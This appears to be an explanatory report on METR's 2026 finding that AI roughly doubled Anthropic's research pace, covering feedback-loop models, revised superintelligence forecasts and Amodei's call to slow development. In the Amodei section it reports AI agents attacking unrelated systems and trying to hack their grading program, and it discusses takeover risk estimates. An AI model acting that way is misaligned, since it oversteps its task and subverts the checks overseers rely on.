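Better models should eventually lead to more discoveries. On August 14, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms, looking for a change in pace around January 2026 (*How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR, 2026). AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

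Security has sped up dramatically. The table compares the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in four sets of software, with the last column converting the 2026 figures to a full year:

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

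Many of the additional discoveries matter less than earlier ones. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities credited to AI in 2026, 12 had the lowest severity rating. Across all software, disclosed vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number attackers were known to exploit grew by only 10%. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a disclosed vulnerability, so this gap may narrow. For now, it resembles the gap between how much code Anthropic's engineers merge and how much research they get done.

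Mathematics has probably sped up too, but METR found this hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though this count doesn't measure their quality. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, but such problems are solved so rarely that three solutions are weak evidence of a trend.

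Algorithms are the most relevant of the three to Anthropic, and METR found no clear acceleration in them. It examined seven records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of commercial optimization software, and the best proven bound on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices. Under Greenblatt's constants, doubling overall progress would require a 2.5-fold speedup in algorithmic progress, and none of the records shows a speedup close to that.

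Most of these problems have little to do with training language models. The closest is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The five contributions credited to AI accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Improvements were rare from January to August 2025 but have come regularly since September, just before the bend in Anthropic's trend. METR thinks contestants may have been using AI without mentioning it, but could not tell whether progress had really accelerated.

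METR finds the lack of a wider speedup puzzling. In January 2026, researchers used a simple model and very little computing power to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried. If records are that easy to break, the public series should be improving faster. One possible reason they aren't is that companies have spent heavily on having AI look for vulnerabilities, but few people would spend as much on a chess engine.

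Secrecy may also explain the flat public records. AI companies have strong reasons to keep better training methods secret. Anthropic has limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help with developing frontier language models, so contestants in a public speedrun may get weaker AI help than Anthropic's own researchers do. Flat public records would then be consistent with a doubling inside Anthropic, but public records of algorithms could do little to confirm one.

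## Whether faster research would keep getting faster

Anthropic's doubled pace could keep rising or hold steady. On November 12, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought published a short analysis of METR's assessment, which he took as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He took it as moderate evidence for a second prediction, an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating after that automation, even with a fixed supply of computing power, until AI far exceeded human ability.

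He reasons that automation is nearer because AI already speeds up research more than he had realised and is improving faster. An intelligence explosion is harder to judge because it depends on what happens after automation. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why this need not follow. Each discovery makes AI a better researcher but also leaves fewer easy discoveries. If research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, progress slows even in a fully automated laboratory.

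### Davidson's loop

Davidson describes the process as a three-stage loop. A higher score on the capabilities index gives a company more research labour. More labour increases its total research effort, which combines labour with compute. More effort then raises the score. He revised the post on November 18, mostly to make it more cautious.

Davidson changed his mind most about how much labour a higher score provides, and called this stage "much stronger" than he had thought. In the year METR studied, scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, which seems to have added much more labour than he had expected. But METR published no direct measurement of the labour. Estimates inferred from the doubling range from about 2 to more than 20, so the evidence supports the direction of his change better than its size.

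The step from labour to total effort depends on whether researchers can make progress without more compute. Davidson mentions economists who think faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. In his first version, he wrote that METR's finding ruled this view out, because the pace had doubled while compute growth had not sped up. The revision mentions only training compute and concludes that the finding "counts against the most extreme bottleneck view". The softer wording is right, because METR did not rule out faster growth in research compute. Davidson now considers this step only slightly stronger than he used to.

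He always found a milder view more plausible, that compute will limit the speedup only once research runs at several times today's pace. An invented example shows why a doubling of research speed can't test this view. Suppose people's work takes four fifths of a research project's time, and waiting for chips takes the rest. If AI makes the people 2.5 times as fast, the project takes 52% as long, so research runs about 1.9 times as fast. If it makes them ten times as fast, research runs 3.6 times as fast, and however fast they work, research can't run more than five times as fast. A company whose research was running 1.9 times as fast would see little sign of that limit.

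Davidson credits a small part of the speedup to research getting easier, so he also thinks effort now yields slightly more capability than he had believed. Anyone who doubts that AI's labour caused most of the speedup has to raise this estimate more, because if models started improving faster without much added labour from AI, the same effort must have produced more progress. Under either explanation, the feedback loop is stronger than people thought. A sceptic who credits reinforcement learning with the speedup therefore has some reason to expect more from automated research, since automated researchers would also get more progress from the same effort.

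This argument has two gaps. The first, which Davidson acknowledged in his revision, is that hiring or growth in experiment compute might have sped up instead. Ten days later, Tadepalli argued that growth in research compute had sped up. If so, a smaller rise in labour explains the doubling, and the yield of effort need not have changed. The second gap is that Anthropic may have been catching up. A company that adopts a method its rivals have already developed makes a lot of progress with little effort, but that progress is weak evidence of how much effort the next new method will take.

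### When the loop sustains itself

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR wrote the economics paper with seven other economists. They avoid the term recursive self-improvement, which people use in too many ways, and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration". This means that better AI is enough to speed up progress with no growth in the human workforce, training compute or other outside inputs. The condition is:

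return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Each of the three terms is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measured while progress is steady. The response of effort to capability covers Davidson's first two stages, and the other two terms together cover his last. Progress accelerates if the product of the three terms is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1 unless the company keeps adding people and chips.

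Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. Each doubling of efficiency therefore makes the next doubling take twice as much effort. From public data, they estimate that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the capabilities index. So the loop sustains itself only if a model that scores 4.5 points higher at least doubles the company's research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

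Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months. If each point adds 18% to research effort, 4.5 points multiply effort by 2.25 (e^(0.18 × 4.5)). The next doubling needs twice the effort, so it takes 2 ÷ 2.25 = 89% as long, or about 5.3 months. If each point adds only 9%, 4.5 points multiply effort by 1.5, and the next doubling takes 2 ÷ 1.5 = 133% as long, or eight months.

| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Months needed at 18% per point | Months needed at 9% per point |
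|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 5.3 | 8 |
| Third | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 14.2 |
| Fifth | 3.7 | 19 |
| All five | 24 | 58 |

In the faster case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 54 months if the percentages never changed. That is impossible, so the percentages would have to fall at some point. The practical question is how far AI would advance before then.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

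The slower case uses the paper's rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive by the time of the Mythos Preview survey, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and labour is only one part of research effort, so the true figure would be lower. But they expect it to rise as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

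The October staff poll does not change this conclusion much. The speedup staff reported tripled in the six months after April, from about 4x to about 12x. At its new pace, Anthropic's internal index rises 14 or 15 points in six months, so the speedup grew about 8% per point. The two indexes use slightly different scales, and both polls are crude. But even with the staff's high figures, the feedback loop is only about half as strong as it would need to be for research to keep getting faster.

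The 15% threshold is uncertain too. The authors cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when all stages of training are counted. With the same growth in effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. Davidson has this kind of change in mind when he raises his estimate of what effort yields. However, a tenfold improvement in algorithms would by itself add about 15 points a year to the index. That was Anthropic's entire pace before October 2025, so growth in training compute would have contributed nothing.

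A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a lot. Suppose its strength is 0.6, roughly what 9% per point implies. Each gain then leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, a third 0.36 times the original, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. If the company keeps adding people and chips at the old rate, algorithmic progress gradually levels off at 2.5 times its old pace. Under Greenblatt's constants, that is exactly the increase needed to double overall progress. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if the company stopped growing.

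*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number". This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, and acceleration may not be visible yet when it rises above 1, so a company's current pace is a poor guide to whether it has passed the threshold. Measurements of how much each new model helps researchers would be more useful.

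Cotra considers it a reasonable default that AI will speed researchers up more and more as it improves. That is probably true on either side of the threshold, because even in the slower case above, effort rises by half with every doubling. That increase is too small to keep up with the difficulty.

### What METR saw ahead

According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further. Lorica adds that the finding covers the next year, and Davidson notes that METR is not confident about it. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, so readers can't tell which ones METR examined most closely or how near any of them seemed.

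The absence of bottlenecks over twelve months matters to anyone planning for 2027, but it does not settle whether an explosion in research speed would follow. A company working at twice its old pace might not notice a limit that would appear at five times the old pace. Staff are also more likely to notice what delays them now than what would delay them at several times the speed.

Whitfill and Cunningham had taken a similar position in a July 2026 note for METR. They listed many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and chips, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

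Public experiments show strong diminishing returns when agents work alone. In METR's July comparison of agents and people on the nanoGPT speedrun, the agent made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. This does not contradict METR's finding, because the agent's curve comes from a single run and Anthropic's agents work with researchers who can point them at new problems, but it is a reason to doubt that the same returns would continue without those researchers.

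AI may also help with only some parts of the work, which Cunningham and colleagues think would cause "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55%, and making it a thousand times as efficient cuts it only to just over 50%. The spurt therefore ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

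The authors expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and to help less with designing new model architectures. If they are right, a company could see several quick gains in a row and mistake them for a lasting acceleration.

### Experiments and the scale of training

Davidson's main remaining doubt is that compute for experiments could run short later. AI labour makes the problem worse in one respect, because AI researchers also run on chips, and at some point running more of them leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

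His other doubt concerns scale-dependent algorithms, which help only, or mainly, in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If much of the progress depends on ever larger runs, better researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute.

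The paper illustrates this with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

With training compute at 100 and algorithm quality at 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling quality to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising quality further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the training run is too small to use the improvement. Doubling training compute to 200 then raises capability to 40,000, because the company can now use some of what its researchers had found.

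Past progress may have favoured large runs only because companies kept making their runs larger and looked for methods to suit them. If compute were fixed, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical estimates can't show how well that search would go. Davidson counts METR's finding on bottlenecks as slight evidence against scale dependence. But Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the year METR studied, so the company's progress that year doesn't show how fast it could improve without larger runs.

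Compute is also unlikely to stay fixed in practice. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This second loop could keep progress accelerating even if the first is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly than the first. It also depends on electricity, investors and local consent to new data centres, any of which could hold it back.

Davidson concludes that METR's assessment makes accelerating progress more likely, but he does not find the evidence overwhelming and writes that it "could still go either way". He is less convinced than the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. He also warns against taking much comfort if the feedback loop fades. In his first version, he estimated that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and wrote that "we can't handle that". He later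 replaced the estimate with "much faster". If he was measuring from the old pace, two to three times looks low, because METR had found a doubling at a company where people still took part in all the measured work.

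## How forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project drew a bolder conclusion from METR's assessment than Davidson did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

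These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters are calling for one, and if it happens, a missed date won't be evidence that they misjudged the technology.

### How a doubling became "five months ahead"

Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They based this on METR's two main figures, a doubling of the pace of progress and an 80% share of the speedup for AI. Two simple calculations give about the same number. If the causes of the speedup multiply, AI accounts for 80% of its logarithm, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. If they add, AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, which gives 1.72 from the benchmark figure of 1.9 and 1.8 from an exact doubling.

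The choice between the two calculations matters much less than METR's uncertainty about the size of the speedup. The first calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range, 1.3, and 2.4 at the high end, 3. Tadepalli later assigned 44% of the credit to AI's labour, which gives only 1.36.

The group compared its figure of 1.7 with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that several of its members had helped to write. *AI 2027* describes how AI might come to automate its own research during 2027. At one stage, its fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to make 1.5 weeks' worth of algorithmic progress in a week, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. With Greenblatt's constants, that speedup in algorithms alone would make overall progress about 1.33 times as fast.

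For a fair comparison, the group reproduced the scenario's rough trend in its forecasting model. In that reproduction, overall progress reaches 1.7 times its old pace around April 2027. METR's figures imply that Anthropic reached that pace by early November 2026, five months earlier. Greenblatt, whose comparison Jurkovic (2026) cites in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, estimates that the scenario reaches it in about March 2027.

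"Five months ahead" describes how much AI speeds up research, not how good the models are. On other measures, the real world has been slower than the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. If progress has run at 75% of the predicted pace since April 2025, the models in November 2026 would be roughly where the scenario had them in June, about five months behind, even though their contribution to research is five months ahead.

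### A result the group's own model had nearly ruled out

The AI Futures Project's forecasts had already moved both earlier and later. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people generally, but their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A large part of the delay came about because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point, an assumption that METR's finding contradicts.

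The dates then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone, which is easier than a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland was very uncertain, giving a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

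One of the August methods shows how much such dates depend on the assumed rate of progress. It assumes that the gain from AI in coding, meaning the coding speedup minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the speedup at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speedup needed for an Automated Coder at 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, close to the trend in Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027.

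METR's assessment still surprised the group. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

A result this unlikely under the model is evidence against the model, but the low probability is also a reason to doubt the result. Suppose someone fully trusts the model's 4% chance that the true factor is at least 1.7, and thinks METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if that is true as if it is false. The report then raises the chance from 4% to only 29%. To get past 50%, the report would have to be more than 24 times as likely, and a figure METR itself called a guess is probably not such strong evidence. Someone who already doubts the model would need less evidence.

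### Six methods, from February 2027 to mid-2028

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The group's model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 | METR is right about the doubling and AI's share |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at its recent pace |
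| Trend in how much each index point adds to AI's help | July or December 2027 | AI gave no real help a year ago (July), or staff reports are accurate (December) |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Automation does not speed up the trend |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion |
| Trend in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | The uplift keeps growing exponentially |

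The earliest date comes from the most elaborate method. The model simulates many possible futures with different assumptions, and the group discarded those in which AI was not speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Half of the remaining futures reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027, three months later. In the typical remaining future, AI already matched the median researcher's research judgement in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's opinion that judgement is its models' weakest point, or with METR's finding that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful.

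The date gets later if the simulated futures must also show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, roughly Todd's estimate that spring. In those futures, AI's extra contribution grows from 0.2 to 0.7 times the old pace in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. That is very fast, but most of the futures selected by the first test alone grow even faster.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns that small changes in an acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. The May speedup is a good example, because nobody measured it to within a tenth. If it was 1.2, AI's contribution was doubling every 3.3 months and, at that rate, would be about 13 times the old pace by the end of 2027. A speedup of 1.3 would mean a doubling time of 4.9 months and a contribution only about five times the old pace by the same date.

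The simpler methods avoid this problem, but most of them ignore the extra speed that further automation would bring, so the group thinks some are too conservative. It also accepts that staff reports may be too optimistic. The group tried to work out why its model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so using it to forecast the next year is risky. The later dates from the simpler trends look safer than February, and 2027 or 2028 is still a reasonable guess based on those trends.

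### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra had published an extrapolation with an even shorter timeline on November 6. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, and that this is much earlier than most outside researchers had projected, including the *AI 2027* team. Given her qualifications, this is better read as what the trend would imply than as her own prediction. She considered the assessment itself the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

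A year could be enough if each gain brings the next one quickly. Suppose models now improve at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again each time they make what used to be a year's progress. The first year's worth of progress would take six months, the next three months, and the one after that six weeks. If this continued, the total time would approach twelve months and the pace would become infinite, so something would have to stop the process before then.

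If a doubling instead takes two years' worth of progress, the same calculation gives two years. That assumption is closer to what METR observed, because Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress while the pace doubled. If research gets harder faster than AI improves, as rough estimates from Cunningham and colleagues suggest, the pace levels off. So the trend alone can't support a forecast of "within a year".

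Jurkovic, who had worked on METR's October review of Anthropic's Risk Report, gave a more cautious date a week later. He thought the median date for superintelligence might be in early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow development. He treated METR's assessment as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, even allowing for possible mistakes in the assessment and uncertainty about how fast progress would be after automation.

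Todd started from different data, the levels of automation that Anthropic published in September. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calculated that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives similar dates. The share of work that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August, and at that rate it would reach half by February 2027 and 100% about a year later.

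Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone, so there is no upward trend in full automation to extrapolate. Todd's later date is based on the assumption that people will stop taking part in the work soon after Claude starts leading it.

Todd (2026) has some evidence that forecasters should lean towards earlier dates. In October, he scored 18 months of predictions for *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. He had underestimated it too, even though in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

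### Other forecasters who moved, and one who stayed further out

In an interview published on November 16, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of AI taking over in that time nearer 10% than 1%, and considerably above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He said the danger had gone from a hypothetical one at some point in the future to a severe one within six to twelve months.

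The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, has a later date. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defended his expectation of superintelligence by 2030. He had not always expected rapid automation, and for a year and a half had been one of the best-known people arguing that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

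The AI researcher Ege Erdil remains much less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed less than he had expected when they met on his podcast. Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are useful because people can check them within a year.

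The forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (Kokotajlo previously gave 50% before 2029) |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |
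| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps in early 2028 |
| Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |

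Christiano's estimate of one in three and the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% cover similar milestones and nearly the same months, so the two forecasts are closer than the Project's more dramatic language suggests. If no Superhuman AI Researcher appears by the end of 2027 and nobody has slowed development, that will count most clearly against the AI Futures Project, which called one likely that year. Todd described near-full automation by then only as plausible, and Mowshowitz gave odds of under 50%.

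### From AI research to everything else

On November 22, Tadepalli argued that people were moving their dates too quickly. The first objection concerns the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. The AI Futures Project treats this step as one more research milestone, so in its model anything that speeds up AI research also brings superintelligence closer.

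People who expect superintelligence much later usually reject that link. They think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which could be slow to collect however good the researchers are. An AI that designs excellent training methods might still have to wait for the results of medical trials, for example. METR studied only AI research, so its findings should not change the minds of people who expect slow data collection to stall progress. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not thought about it enough to take a firm position.

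Christiano gave a possible answer in his interview when he said that AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that leave people little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, a lack of data from other fields would delay some uses of AI without making it safe. Tadepalli's objection still applies to the forecast of AI that beats experts at virtually all tasks, because that forecast includes the fields where data is lacking. The objection is therefore a good reason to be less confident in the 35% to 65%, but it does not affect the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

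Another of his objections affects both forecasts. In his earlier explainer, Tadepalli showed that if AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, overall progress runs about 1.6 times as fast. He now considers a factor of seven implausible because it implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its research compute, than give up frontier AI.

The 98% figure follows if research output rises only with the square root of headcount, because extra people partly duplicate each other's work. One researcher working seven times as fast would then produce as much as 49 at normal speed, so about 2% of the staff working at the faster speed could match the normal output of the whole staff. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would not accept such a trade.

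OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, if 60% of the staff with frontier AI can match the full staff with GPT-5.2, each person is about 1.3 times as fast. Overall progress would then be only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is higher, but not much higher.

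It is better to ask this than to ask people how many times faster they are, because it makes them consider what they would lose. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since people who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive. Still, the survey leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it covers a different company. Researchers may also struggle to imagine working without two fifths of their colleagues. The answers make a sevenfold uplift at Anthropic harder to believe but don't rule it out.

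Tadepalli also looks outside Anthropic and OpenAI, and argues from Google DeepMind's recovery that having the best internal AI isn't decisive. If it were, a lab with weaker models should have fallen further behind. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting DeepMind as a frontier lab, and six months earlier its best public model was far behind its rivals'. By November, its new Gemini models were doing very well on benchmarks. He concedes that DeepMind's internal models may still trail. Google could also have made up for less AI help with more chips, which would fit his argument that research compute accounts for much of Anthropic's speedup.

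### How much was news, and how much was shared

Mowshowitz also thinks some people overreacted, but for nearly the opposite reason. In his view, the evidence for a speedup was available months earlier, and those who changed their forecasts a lot in November were mostly making up for not having listened. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that their research was accelerating. He changed his own forecast only slightly. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

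He is right that Anthropic had published a speedup of at least 1.5. But a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to make its technology sound powerful, so people could sensibly wait for an outside check. The change from 1.5 to 2 is also larger than it sounds, because it doubles the extra pace from 50% to 100%.

The new dates are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. The AI Futures Project, Cotra, Jurkovic and Davidson all start from METR's doubling, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as another reaction to it. If METR were wrong, at least five forecasters would have to reconsider. The forecasts also share contributors and methods. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft, Jurkovic used Greenblatt's comparison with the scenario, and the AI Futures Project included Davidson's model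 among its methods.

Some of the forecasters' dates depend more than others on the evidence Anthropic redacted. As 凤凰网 reports, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that a public graph supports the speedup of 1.9, but that there is much less public evidence for AI's 80% share and the resulting figure of 1.7. The project's February 2027 date depends directly on the 1.7. The trends in research judgement, automation levels and staff reports do not, and they put a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. A reader who ignores the redacted evidence would therefore put the date several months to a year and a half later.

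Those three trends still depend on Anthropic, which wrote many of the benchmarks, had Claude grade the automation levels and employs the people who answered the polls. Todd's extrapolation doesn't rely on METR's judgement, but it uses the same automation data from Anthropic. OpenAI's survey is one of the few relevant measurements from outside Anthropic, and it suggests a much smaller speedup.

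## Anthropic's calls to slow down and its stock-market listing

The forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among those asking for a slowdown. He published his proposal on September 12, 2026, a month after METR began studying Anthropic and about ten weeks before the company's shares started trading.

### What Amodei asked for

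In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He did not ask them to stop training models, and he expected progress to still seem fast. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Two developments had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network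 of hijacked computers.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Third, democratic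 governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which did not require it to improve its models more slowly. Evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, but their presence does not slow it down.

### What had changed since June

Anthropic's position on this point was the same as in its June essay, where it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking compliance would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead.

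In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. In September, Amodei wrote that the world must slow down, and that democratic countries could start before there was a global agreement.

Embedded evaluators can help check compliance, but METR's assessment shows they are far from solving the problem. If a company promised to slow from twice its old pace to 1.5 times, evaluators whose estimates were as uncertain as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times could not tell whether it had. They could more easily check a promise about something concrete, such as the start date of a training run.

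### From the filing to the first day of trading

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | METR starts work on its assessment |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR staff |
| October 26 | Anthropic files to go public |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment, with the share sale planned for later that month |
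| November 19 | The shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange |
| November 30 | Amodei announces a delay to Anthropic's next model |

Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion as it went to market, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 each and opened at $111.50, 34% higher, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

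At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, the new money would last about two years.

### The charge of inconsistency

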